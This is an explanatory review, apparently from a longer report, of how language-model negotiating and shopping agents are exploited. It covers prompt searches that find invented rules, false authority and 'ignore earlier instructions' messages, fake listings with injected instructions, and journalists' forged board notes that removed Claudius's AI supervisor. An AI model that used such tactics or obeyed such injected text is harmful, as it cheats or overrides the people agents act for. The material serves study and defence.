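Models bargain differently enough that a firm's choice of model affects what it earns. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 obtained an average discount of 6.1% when it bought from a copy of itself and 17.4% when it bought from GPT-3.5. These figures come from only the 39 sets of negotiations in which every pairing under comparison reached a deal. The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. Changing the seller moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, while changing the buyer moved it by only 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller.

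Liang and Xu experimented with three leading models. The table shows the buyer's average share of the surplus for each combination of buyer and seller.

| Seller | GPT-5.2 buying | Gemini 3 Pro buying | Qwen3-Max buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 54% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66% | 79% | 91% |

Qwen3-Max gave away the most as a seller, whichever model was buying, but it was the best buyer against each of the three sellers. Liang and Xu single out Gemini as the strongest model in matches between different providers' models, where it had the highest average share as a buyer. Gemini's average was raised by its deals with Qwen as the seller. Qwen's average as a buyer in those matches had no such benefit, because Qwen bought from itself only in separate tests.

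A firm that wanted the largest share as a buyer would therefore pick Qwen, whichever model the seller used. By the non-transitivity test used for Go, these results look more like differences in skill at each role than like one model exploiting another. A buyer that knew the seller's model could still use that knowledge to decide how much to demand, but none of the agents in these matches adjusted its demands to a known opponent.

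The choice of provider also affects the outcome less than the instructions do. Liang and Xu stated in both agents' prompts how much each side would lose by waiting. In matches between providers, changing those losses moved the buyer's share by about 35 percentage points, while swapping which provider's model did the selling moved it by 7 to 18 points. A counterparty that recognises the model but doesn't know the owner's instructions may therefore lack the more important information.

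### Where the habits might come from

Many people suspect that developers make models too agreeable. After its initial training on text, a chatbot is trained further to give answers people like, which could also teach it to please a negotiating partner. Shah and colleagues suggest this may be why o4-mini built rapport when it should have been assertive.

Liang and Xu argue that a single explanation of this kind doesn't fit their results, because training that pushed every model to favour buyers should make the three providers' models lean the same way. In negotiations between copies of the same model, however, buyers averaged 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. The order stayed the same when the agents could exchange only numbers, so polite language can't be the whole cause.

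Their argument counts against a universal tendency to favour buyers, but it doesn't rule out agreeableness. When an agreeable model plays both sides, its concessions as buyer and as seller can cancel out and have little effect on how the surplus is divided. Agreeableness would have other effects, such as frequent agreement and a pull towards even splits, and Liang and Xu found both.

Takenami and colleagues propose that models pick up anchoring from human writing, which contains the same bias. This is plausible because the models behave so much like people, but the resemblance alone doesn't show how they acquired the bias. To tell whether it comes from human writing or from later training, researchers would have to take one base model, vary its later training and compare how the resulting versions bargain, which none of these experiments did.

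The competition's ruthless and warm entries all ran on GPT-4o-mini, and only their instructions differed. An owner can therefore change some of an agent's bargaining habits without retraining the model.

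## Opponents optimised for profit against language-model negotiators

Instructions alone can change how a model bargains, so a counterparty can search for the instructions that earn it the most against a particular agent. Wang and colleagues (a different team from the one that attacked KataGo) ran such a search in *Profit is the Red Team*. A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses, and here they measured an attack's success only by the opponent's profit.

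### How the search works

GPT-5.2 was the opponent for every target model. It started with a plain prompt that described the game, stated its private cost or value and told it to maximise its own payoff. In each of five rounds, a search program wrote three variations of every prompt in its pool, had the opponent negotiate with the target under each one, and kept the four that earned the most on average. Nobody suggested tactics or judged the conversations.

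At those settings, the search tries at most about 60 prompts. Even with 20 negotiations per prompt, that would be 1,200 short conversations, while the cyclic attacker in Go trained on about a million games. GPT-5.2 can already haggle and persuade, so the search only has to find what works on the target.

The team then ran 20 new negotiations with the winning prompt and 20 with the original, all against the same target. It ran new ones because the top score among dozens of prompts is probably partly due to luck. GPT-5.2 played the opponent in both sets, so the difference can't be due to a stronger model.

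The search had an advantage that a real counterparty might lack, because the target had the same private cost in every negotiation. Although the opponent never saw that cost, the search could still settle on demands suited to it.

### Splitting 100 units

In the main game, two players have up to ten turns to divide 100 units. Each player has a cost of 30, so a deal leaves a surplus of 40 to share. Before the search, the opponent earned close to half of that surplus. If the opponent earns more than 40, the target takes a loss. For example, when the opponent earns 65, the target ends up with −25, whereas refusing the deal would have given it 0.

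| Target | Opponent's surplus before the search | Opponent's surplus after | Target's surplus after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.45 | −24.45 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.85 | −17.85 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.25 | −15.25 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.4 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.1 | −13.1 |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, accepted 5 units out of 100 in all 20 negotiations, far below its cost of 30.

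GPT-5.2 appears to be the most resistant target because it limited its losses by refusing more often. Its row adds up to 26 instead of 40. Since a deal always produces 40 and a breakdown produces nothing, about 65% of its negotiations, or 13 out of 20, must have ended in a deal. In those 13, the opponent earned about 60 on average and GPT-5.2 lost about 20, so it was accepting roughly 10 units out of 100, which is worse than the average terms Kimi-K2, GLM-4.6 or MiniMax-M2.5 agreed to.

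The refusals reduced the opponent's profit less than one might expect. A demand that earns 60 if the target accepts and nothing if it refuses beats a guaranteed 20 on average, as long as the target accepts more than a third of the time. In business, a refusal might also end the relationship, but the parties in these negotiations had no future dealings to lose.

Twenty negotiations per condition are enough to show that the search worked, but not always enough to measure the gain precisely. The paper labels its confidence intervals as intervals for the gain, but centres them on the opponent's final surplus. For GPT-5.2, the stated interval is 25.28 to 52.92, while the gain was 18.85. Centring the interval on the gain gives a range of about 5 to 33. For the other five targets, the gain is several times the margin of error. The paper reports only one optimised opponent per target, so these margins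 don't show how much the result would change if someone repeated the search.

### Trade, a shared project and an auction

The opponent also earned more after the search in the other three games, against all six targets. In the trading game, it rents an AI chip for a day from the target. The rental costs the target $40 to provide and is worth $80 to the opponent. After the search, the opponent paid GPT-OSS-120B about $20 on average, half the target's cost. It paid GPT-5.2 about $43, which left GPT-5.2 with about $3 of the $40 surplus. The search raised the opponent's surplus against GPT-5.2 from $17.85 to $36.75.

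In another game, two players contribute to a project worth 70 to each of them. It goes ahead if they contribute 100 between them, and otherwise they get their money back. GPT-OSS-120B paid the full 100 in all 20 games, losing at least 30 each time, while the opponent paid nothing and gained 70. Against GPT-5.2, the opponent's surplus rose from 16.5 to 31.3.

The fourth game is an auction for an item worth 30 to each of two bidders. Both submit one secret bid, and the higher bidder wins and pays that bid. The optimised opponent talked targets into bidding very low. Its surplus against GPT-OSS-120B rose from 12.2 to 29.15, so it paid less than 1 on average. The smallest increase was 6, against Qwen3-32B. The auction is the weakest evidence of harm to the target, because a losing bidder pays nothing and, when both bids are low, part of the winner's gain comes from the seller.

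### Exploiting habits and lying about the rules

Some of the tactics the search found are familiar from human bargaining, such as opening with extreme offers, claiming false urgency, asking for the target's lowest acceptable price and inventing budget limits. In other cases the opponent made up rules about which offers were allowed, posed as an official in charge of the test, threatened penalties for haggling, or garbled the arithmetic so that a tiny share looked like a large one.

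Wang and colleagues conclude that the opponent relied mainly on negotiation tactics rather than prompt injection, in which a message contains instructions that the target mistakes for legitimate ones. Their own examples don't fit this conclusion well. They sorted the messages into 21 groups, about a dozen of which involve invented rules or claimed authority. In several messages, the opponent told the target to ignore its earlier instructions. But the groups are a rough guide, because the team formed them by similarity of wording and didn't report how much profit each one produced.

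The two kinds of tactic exploit different weaknesses. An agent may habitually concede too much or move towards the other side's first number even when it understands the game correctly, and a counterparty can exploit such habits with offers alone. When a counterparty invents a rule, it misleads the agent about how the game works, and the agent may then respond sensibly to what it believes. For example, accepting 5 units would be right if doing so really earned the agent 95. The agent's mistake is to believe the other side about something its own instructions already cover.

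The size of the losses in the splitting game suggests that false rules caused much of them. An agent that merely concedes too much should stop at its reservation price, and newer models in TERMS-Bench almost never agreed to a losing deal when nobody was trying to trick them. But GPT-5.2 accepted $43 for the chip rental, just above its cost, so ordinary over-concession could explain that result. A search limited to numerical offers would distinguish between the two explanations, but Wang and colleagues didn't run one.

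Huang, Payne and colleagues also found, in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (May 2026), that invented rules sometimes work on strong models. They generated about 30,000 buyer strategies by asking a language model to draw ideas from 2,500 Wikipedia articles, many of them unrelated to bargaining. GPT-5, as the buyer, used these strategies on agents selling coffee beans that cost $4 each. The sellers resisted anchoring and ordinary appeals to authority but sometimes gave in to made-up laws, emergencies and technical limits on payment. As the seller, GPT-5 made a loss in 0.5% of negotiations, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.2% and the much smaller Qwen3-4B in 17.1%. When GPT-5 played both sides without any of these strategies, none of 1,000 negotiations ended in a loss for either side.

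A loss rate of 0.5% is far below the roughly 65% of negotiations in which GPT-5.2 appears to have accepted a bad deal. The games and models differ, but selection is probably the main reason for the gap. Huang and colleagues tried every strategy, good or bad, and didn't adapt any to the seller. If the losses came from a few strategies that work repeatedly, a counterparty could keep those and discard the rest, as the profit search does. A low average loss over many untargeted attacks is weak evidence of how an agent would do against someone who has practised on it.

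A seller can also push a weak model into losses through its offers alone. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its profit when selling to an unmodified copy of itself. Both sides name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. With one of the two training methods, the average price rose by 47% of the surplus and ended above what the goods were worth to the buyer. Under these rules, that can happen only if the buyer bids more than its limit. The other method raised the price by 35%.

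The training changed the seller's offers more than its language, which stayed bland. A language-model judge did rate the trained seller as less honest, but about its own costs, which is an ordinary bluff. The seller also knew the buyer's limit, which a real seller might not. This knowledge had not helped untrained models. With GPT-5.5 on both sides, sellers who knew the buyer's limit got 40.8% of the surplus, compared with 56.0% when neither side knew the other's limit. Cosentino and colleagues had found much the same in their car negotiations, so sellers seem to need training for profit before they can benefit from knowing the buyer's limit.

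### Better bargaining or a targeted exploit?

An opponent trained for profit may simply become a better negotiator. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a mid-sized Qwen3 model to buy products from a copy of itself. The buyer's reward was the share of the surplus it captured, with nothing for a failed negotiation and a penalty for exceeding its budget. The training software blocked any seller reply that went below cost, so the buyer couldn't learn to trick sellers into selling at a loss.

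The trained buyer earned an average reward of 0.77, compared with 0.01 before training and 0.40 for GPT-5.4 in the same role. Early in training, it opened so low that sellers walked away, and it had to learn how hard it could bargain. In one example, the untrained model had a budget of $56, opened at $50 and paid the full $56 on its second turn. The trained model opened at $10 and bought the same item for $30.

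The trained buyer also did well against GPT-5.4, a seller it hadn't trained against. It earned 0.41, while GPT-5.4 earned 0.18 when buying from a copy of itself. (The paper gives the same two figures for completed deals only, although a quarter of the trained buyer's negotiations failed. If the figures do cover only completed deals, the rewards across all negotiations are nearer 0.31 and 0.17.) Both buyers earned about half as much as they had against the Qwen3 seller, which suggests that the trained buyer earned less because GPT-5.4 is a tougher seller, not because its tactics worked only on Qwen3. Most of what it learned therefore looks like general skill. Its reward fell to 0.12 against a seller told to refuse nearly every offer, so even a skilled buyer gets little from an agent that won't make concessions.

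Wang and colleagues don't report whether a prompt optimised against one target works on another, so it is hard to say how much of the opponent's gain depended on the particular target and how much came from tricks that would work on many models.

*Profit is the Red Team* also has no theoretical benchmark, since it compares the opponent only with its earlier self. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* appeared at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, as did Wang and colleagues' study. It uses auctions, markets and public-goods games in which researchers can calculate the Nash equilibrium, and compares language models' play with that equilibrium. It also matches the models against rational and adversarial opponents. The models conceded too much, gave way to anchoring and pressure, and often reached inefficient outcomes even in simple games. Inefficiency doesn't show that anyone profited,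 so the matches against adversarial opponents are more direct evidence of whether the models can be exploited.

A counterparty that can't practise on a copy of its opponent has a harder time. *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that adjusted their strategy during a live game to what the opponent had done so far. Over 334 games of each type, these agents scored 2.5 percentile points higher in bargaining, 1.9 in negotiation and 5.9 in persuasion than agents that didn't use this information. All three gains could be due to chance. The researchers had written the adjustment rules in advance, so a system that searched for its own might do better.

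How much a counterparty can extract also depends heavily on the test, so a result from one set-up is a poor estimate for another. In Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash gave away nearly all the surplus when buying from an ordinary seller. Adversarial sellers did no better, because almost nothing was left to take. But in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) used an adapted version of the same buying game, and GPT-4.1 captured 80% of the surplus. *SocialReasoning-Bench* also tested the agents on scheduling meetings. They got better results there against ordinary counterparties, and adversarial ones pushed most of them towards worse times.

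### Turning the attacks into rules for the target

Wang and colleagues also used the attacks to protect the targets. They collected negotiations in which a target did worse than it would have by walking away and, for the auction, games in which the opponent earned at least 25. They had the target model summarise its mistakes as a short list of rules, then added the list to its prompt and changed nothing else.

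Against the same opponent, every target's average surplus in the splitting game became positive, ranging from 1.55 for MiniMax-M2.5 to 9.30 for GPT-5.2. GPT-OSS-120B's average rose from −25 to 7. Average surplus also became positive in the trading and project games, and in the auction the opponent no longer earned 25 or more in any game.

The rules prevented losses on average but didn't restore an even split, which would have given each target 20. With the rules, Qwen3-32B averaged exactly 5, and the published interval for its improvement has zero width, which suggests it got 5 every time. If so, the opponent still took 35 of the 40 units, compared with 21 before the search. The team didn't test the protected agents against honest counterparties, so the rules may have made them turn down good deals.

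General advice seems to help less than rules drawn from actual attacks. When Microsoft Research told buyers to consult every source and push for the best outcome, GPT-5.4's share of the surplus rose by 12 percentage points, but GPT-4.1's hardly changed. However, those buyers played a different game and started from a poor share of the surplus rather than heavy losses.

A list of known tricks should protect an agent against the opponent that used them. A harder test is to train a new opponent against the protected agent, and Gleave and colleagues' retrained runner failed it. Wang and colleagues describe only preliminary results for this test, without figures. Their protected agents still did well in most settings, but a minority of cases needed more rounds of attack and repair.

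## Shopping and shopkeeping agents

Most online shops don't haggle: the seller sets the price and writes the page, and the buyer's agent either accepts the offer or goes elsewhere. Some of the simulated buyers that Zhu and colleagues tested went over budget when haggling. A shopping agent can also waste its owner's money without breaking any limit, for instance by paying $147 for headphones when an equally good pair costs $130. A seller that knows what influences an agent's choice can add it to the page and raise the price.

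Agents' choices depend on things that sellers control. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues varied prices, ratings and persuasive messages in a realistic web shop, and the agents' choices shifted by large and predictable amounts. These shifts don't show how much money a seller could make from them.

### What a sentence is worth

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the effect in money. They showed a model two products with matching prices, ratings and specifications, added one sentence to the description of one of them, and asked which the model would recommend. They then raised the price of that product in steps, up to 26% above the other. The sentence's value is the premium at which the model stops favouring the product:

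value of the sentence = the smallest g at which S(g) ≤ ½

S(g) is the share of trials in which the model picks the product with the sentence when that product costs a fraction g more than the other. Each product was listed first in half of the trials, so a preference for the first position couldn't distort the result.

At equal prices, GPT-4o chose headphones described as "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" in all 144 trials. It kept favouring them until they cost 12.9% more, or about $17 on a $130 pair. GPT-4o also chose headphones described with a neutral factual sentence in nearly every trial at equal prices, but that preference disappeared once they cost about 2% more. A test at equal prices alone would therefore have made the two sentences look equally powerful.

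The premium measures a sentence's strength, but adding all of it to the price may not be the most profitable choice. Suppose the headphones cost the seller $100 and both pairs sell for $130. Without the sentence, the seller sells to half the shoppers and earns an average of $15 per shopper. With the sentence and a price of $147, it still sells to half and earns $23.50 per shopper. If it adds the sentence and keeps the price at $130, it sells to every shopper and earns $30 per shopper. The most profitable price is probably somewhere between $130 and $147.

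Paying more for a best-seller can be reasonable, because 10,000 buyers are some evidence of quality. A better test of exploitation is to compare two descriptions that state the same fact. GPT-4o favoured a product described as "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" over one described as "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", even when the first cost up to 22.3% more and the agent's owner gained nothing for the higher price.

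The table shows the premiums for headphones. Its last column gives the share of trials in which a model chose the more expensive of two identical products when their prices differed by 10%. Jev, from the company TypeSafe AI, outputs a probability for each option instead of text.

| Model | Best-seller claim | "Recommended by audio experts" | "Keep it" rather than "returns it" | Chose the dearer of two identical products |
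|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 19.8% | 22.3% | 1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.4% | 8.4% | 1.6% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet | 1.8% | 1.6% | 7.6% | 1% |
| Claude Haiku | 9.8% | 4.0% | 9.3% | 18% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.4% | 14.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Nova Micro | Over 110% | 1.9% | Over 110% | 44% |
| Jev | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |

Amazon's Nova Micro hardly reacts to price, so a seller could charge it more without any persuasive wording. With the other models, the seller needs to know which one is shopping. The phrase "Only a few left in stock" made GPT-4o choose the product in 95% of equal-price trials, although it would pay only 1.6% extra. The same phrase made Claude Sonnet less likely to choose the product, which it did only 19% of the time.

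A seller can find effective wording by testing it on a purchased copy of the model. Buecheler and colleagues scored nine sentences this way and retested the best one in new trials, where it scored 13.3 percentage points above the average of the nine. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports a separate experiment in which a seller's agent made small changes to product descriptions to suit the shopper's query, and the seller's market share rose significantly.

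These gains may not last. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* also found that a model update can drastically reshuffle market shares. Rivals can also copy a sentence that works. The premiums are rough estimates. They moved by up to 8 points when Buecheler and colleagues reworded the request, and they come from six pairs of products in each of two categories. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a live shop offers more than two products and includes reviews.

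### Position and the first offer

The platform usually controls the order of products on a page and can sell the best positions. Buecheler and colleagues used the same method to price the first position. It was worth at most 3.2% for highly price-sensitive models, but 14% for GPT-4o mini and more than 80% for Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B picked whichever product came first about 97% of the time.

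Agents don't always favour the first result, however. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, gave agents search results that listed three identical businesses. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often, but the small model Qwen3-4B chose the third 57.1% of the time for restaurants and 66.7% for contractors. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* reports strong position preferences that vary between providers and between versions of a model, even when the agent reads plain text instead of a web page. A platform would therefore have to identify the model before it could exploit its preference, and Lugoloobi and colleagues' results suggest that an agent's clicks and pauses can reveal which model it uses.

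An agent's preference for one of three identical businesses costs the buyer nothing, but the buyer overpays if someone puts a more expensive or worse product in the position the agent favours.

Agents showed a much stronger preference for whichever business made an offer first. Bansal and colleagues work mainly at Microsoft, and their marketplace simulates the whole purchase. A customer's agent searches for businesses, sends them questions, receives proposals and pays for one. The customer's benefit is

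U = V × F − P

where P is the price, F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and V is the value of a suitable order, set at twice its average price. Depending on the model and the market, agents accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first one every time in some conditions.

Suppose an order is worth $40 to a customer and the average price is $20, so the customer usually gains $20. If a business replies instantly and asks for $30, an agent that takes the first acceptable offer leaves the customer with a gain of only $10, and the business collects $10 more than usual by replying quickly. This example assumes the agent would accept $30. Bansal and colleagues measured how often agents took the first proposal, but not how overpriced it had to be before they waited for another.

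### Details that cost something to inspect

A seller can also profit from what an agent doesn't check. A 250-gram bag of coffee at $6 costs $24 a kilogram, while a 400-gram bag at $8 costs $20 a kilogram. An agent that never looks up the weight will buy the smaller bag because its listed price is lower.

Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University built a simulated shop called Tool-Lab, where an agent has to request each piece of information separately, so the researchers can see what it left out. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports how eight models chose between coffee products. With a vaguely worded goal and free information, they picked the lowest unit price in 89% of sessions. When each request carried a simulated charge of $10, the figure fell to 29%, and the models often skipped the package weight and the cents in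 the price. When the goal specified the lowest price per weight, the charge reduced the rate only from 94% to 83%.

Splitting a price into dollars and cents is artificial, so Wadi and Ma repeated part of the test with the price in one field. Models still sometimes ignored the weight.

Some of this may not have been a mistake. Ten dollars is more than most people would save on a bag of coffee, so an agent that took the charge seriously had good reason to stop looking. The vague goal also left it unclear whether the buyer wanted the lowest unit price. But both sides could use the contrast between the two goals. A seller could make comparison harder by putting weights or delivery charges several pages deep, and an owner could undo much of the effect by stating exactly what to minimise. In Tool-Lab the researchers set the charge, so the results don't show how much a seller would earn from hiding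 details.

### Fake deals and false credentials

A seller can display a discount without lowering the real price, or without having anything to sell. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) describes the largest recent test of such offers, in which nine models did Christmas shopping across 6,156 runs. They bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of the runs, and Claude Opus was the only model that never bought one.

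If the runs were divided evenly, each model had 684, and the eight that fell for the deal bought it about 42% of the time on average. Zero purchases in 684 runs would put Claude Opus's true rate below about 0.5% for the same deal, although a different deal might fool it. The high failure rate is a bad sign for the agents' owners because the deal was meant to be easy to spot. But the 37% is a purchase rate, and a seller's profit would also depend on the price and on whether the buyer could get the money back. These results don't show that every discount label would work, and Nordqvist warns against drawing that conclusion from Tool-Lab, which also examined promotional wording.

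Bansal and colleagues tested other kinds of false claim by letting some businesses in their marketplace lie in their descriptions. Some invented customer reviews or awards, such as a mention in the Michelin guide. Others warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants or inserted text that looked like a system instruction to choose their own business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B paid the dishonest businesses more often, and businesses that used false instructions often received every payment.

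This is stronger evidence of exploitation than the position tests, because the counterparty acted deliberately and received the money. The researchers wrote the claims in advance and didn't adapt them to each model, so a business that kept whichever lies worked would probably do better, as Wang and colleagues' optimised negotiator did. However, a real business would risk legal trouble by inventing awards, but not by adding a true sentence about its sales.

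### Mistakes without an exploiter

Shopping agents also fail when nobody is trying to mislead them. The payment company Visa had 22 agents make 15 shopping trips each for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Roberts (2026) reports in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* that the agents succeeded about 57% of the time overall. Agents from Google and Meta did best, at 82%, followed by a Claude agent at 76%. The five most expensive models averaged 67% and the five cheapest 50%.

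Each simulated customer had a list of requirements, such as a 30-day return window or compatibility with a child's games console, but volunteered only some of them, so the agent had to ask for the rest. Many agents bought the wrong product or failed to suggest a suitable one. No seller caused these mistakes, though some seller would benefit from each wrong purchase. Visa's figures don't show that a seller could steer the mistakes towards its own products.

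When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results in the Microsoft marketplace from three to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to do minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. The researchers suspect that longer lists led agents into conversations with unsuitable businesses, whose early proposals they accepted. A platform or a group of sellers could perhaps cause this error deliberately by filling the results with poor matches, but the experiment didn't test this.

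*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) simulated a shopping assistant that questions the customer before recommending one of two products. When the assistant was explicitly told not to ask about an attribute that favoured the rival product, customers ended up slightly worse off on a scale invented for the study. A mild commercial incentive had no effect. According to the study, a perfectly rational chooser would also go wrong if given the same incomplete information, so the weakness comes from who asks the questions rather than from a habit of language models.

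### Shopkeepers that gave away their stock

When the agent is the seller, a customer can attack it through conversation. The most public example is Project Vend, an experiment in which Anthropic had an agent called Claudius run a vending machine in its San Francisco office. Claudius also made many errors on its own. It ordered tungsten cubes, invented details about the business and said it would appear in person wearing a blazer and a red tie, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

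Anthropic then moved the experiment to the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal, where nearly 70 journalists could talk to Claudius in a Slack channel. They twice persuaded it to cut every price to zero. The first time, they convinced it to embrace its "communist roots". The second time, Claudius had an AI supervisor, and the journalists used forged notes of a board meeting that suspended the supervisor's authority. Claudius also approved orders for a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, all of which arrived and went to the staff for free. Claudius finished more than $1,000 in the red.

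The customers gained at the shop's expense. The forged notes worked like the invented rules in Wang and colleagues' splitting game, by changing what the agent treated as its instructions. Adding a supervisor didn't help once Claudius accepted a document removing that supervisor.

But the journalists had unusually good conditions for an attack. Dozens of people could try different stories on the same agent, failed attempts carried no penalty, and a single success cut the price for everyone. The shop was also an experiment, which encouraged mischief. In an ordinary business, a customer who forged the company's board minutes to get a free games console could expect the company to cancel the order or take more serious action.

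Anthropic's later experiment, Project Deal, replaced the single shopkeeper with an internal marketplace modelled on Craigslist, where agents negotiated with each other on behalf of people. Because the agents faced other agents instead of people, the results can't show whether Claudius became harder to talk into a bad price.

### Losses outside tests

Outside experiments, the reported losses come mainly from people who followed a chatbot's recommendation and paid a fraudulent shop themselves. Android Authority, citing The Guardian, describes cloned shops that appeared in ChatGPT's shopping results under the names of the British retailers Russell & Bromley and Dunelm. Customers who ordered lost their money and exposed their payment details. Russell & Bromley had gone into administration in January 2026 and no longer had its own website, so shoppers who asked for it were easy to misdirect. A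 writer for Tom's Guide lost $150 on a swimsuit from a shop that an AI tool had recommended.

In some cases, criminals may be deliberately exploiting how ChatGPT finds shops. ARY News' *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites* reports that the cloned sites offered discounts of up to 80%, and that Anna Jones of the scam-detection service Ask Silver suspects criminals planted pages for ChatGPT to pick up. But the criminals may only have built sites convincing enough to fool both people and software. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) describes the chatbots as steering shoppers to such sites by accident.

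Nobody has a good estimate of total losses to fake online stores. Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026) cites the firm Podqi's finding that more than 18% of chatbot answers pointed to fraudulent or invalid websites, but an invalid address may be just a dead link that costs shoppers no money. It also cites the firm Spokeo's count of 65 fake sites imitating 60 brands, but that count doesn't show how many people bought from them.

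Agents that pay by themselves would remove a person's chance to notice that a shop looks wrong. A coalition of global banks warned in September 2026 that such agents could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams, fraud*). The warning included no estimate of losses. The experiments haven't caused customers any losses. The OECD's *Microsoft's AI Agents in Simulated Marketplace Fall for Scams and Show Vulnerabilities* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classifies coverage of the Microsoft marketplace as background information because nobody was harmed.

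## Trading algorithms whose orders can be predicted

Shopping experiments rarely show how much a seller earns from an agent's mistakes. Such profits are easier to measure in financial markets, because every trade has a recorded price. Some trading programs react to each trade in a fixed way, so a counterparty that knows the reaction can trigger it and then trade against it.

### Raising a price and selling at it

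A market maker offers both to buy and to sell a share, and earns the spread, the gap between its two prices. Suppose a program buys at $100.00 and sells at $100.40, up to 1,000 shares at a time. It raises both prices by $0.10 whenever someone buys from it, however few shares, and lowers both by $0.10 whenever someone sells to it.

A trader buys 1,000 shares from a trading program at $100.40, then makes nine more purchases of 10 shares each, at prices rising from $100.50 to $101.30. The program's buying price is now $101.00, so the trader sells the 1,000 shares back at that price and gains $600. The buying price then drops to $100.90, the average cost of the other 90 shares, so the trader sells those and breaks even on them.

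If Q is the size of the large purchase, n the total number of purchases, d the step and s the spread, the gain on the large purchase is

Q × (n × d − s)

The first four purchases only make up for the spread, and each one after that adds $100 in profit. The method works because a 10-share purchase moves the price as much as a 1,000-share purchase. If the small purchases moved it a hundredth as much, all nine together would raise it by less than a cent, and the trader would lose about $0.29 a share.

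Fees can also remove the profit. The trader placed 12 orders, so a commission of $20 per order would leave $360, and one of $50 would leave nothing. The profit depends on the size of the program's orders too. If the program bought only 100 shares at each price, it would lower its price ten times while the trader was selling the large block. The trader would then need 21 orders and would earn $69 before fees from the same ten purchases.

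### The Norwegian day traders

Two day traders in Norway made money this way in 2007 and 2008. Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* names them as Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby. Both traded against a market-making program run by Timber Hill, a unit of the American firm Interactive Brokers. They didn't know each other and found the same flaw in the program independently, according to the judgment of Norway's Supreme Court, Norges Høyesterett (2012).

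The program changed its prices after every trade, large or small. The traders began with a fairly large purchase, made a series of small ones to push the price up, and sold everything back. They also did the reverse, selling first and buying back at a lower price. The program lowered its prices as they sold, so they received less for the last shares than for the first.

Neither man needed a copy of the program to predict its behaviour. Information Age reported that Larsen told a Norwegian newspaper the behaviour was fairly obvious: "After acting against it a few times, you see how it ..." The exchange also confirmed after each trade that Timber Hill was on the other side.

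One man was charged over 42 episodes, in which he gained 243,000 kroner before commission, or about 5,800 per episode. The other was charged over 30 episodes and gained 156,442 kroner, or about 5,200 per episode. They sometimes lost money. The method worked only in thinly traded shares, where few other orders would interfere, and they usually had to finish within minutes.

The trades repeatedly set off alarms at the Oslo stock exchange, which halted trading in one of the shares on 14 March 2008. In October 2010 a district court convicted both men of market manipulation. It gave them suspended sentences of 120 and 90 days and confiscated 165,000 and 105,000 kroner. An appeal court acquitted them a year later, and on 2 May 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by three votes to two.

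All the judges agreed that the trades gave misleading signals about demand and produced an artificial price, which met the legal definition of manipulation. The majority still acquitted the men, with some doubt, under an unwritten exception for conduct that lawmakers hadn't meant to punish. The men had acted openly, given no false information and done little harm to the wider market, and expert witnesses said that traders generally accepted such behaviour. The majority also reasoned that a firm might sensibly choose an imperfect program and accept some losses to observant counterparties, because a better program could cost more than it saved. It was reluctant to criminalise trading that adapted to an imperfect program.

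The dissenting judges saw no legitimate purpose in creating a false price just to profit from it. They also rejected the comparison with outwitting an unskilled trader. A person who kept losing money this way would soon stop, but the program continued for months because nobody responsible for it noticed. Timber Hill eventually changed how the program reacted, which ended the opportunity.

### Baiting the bots on Ethereum

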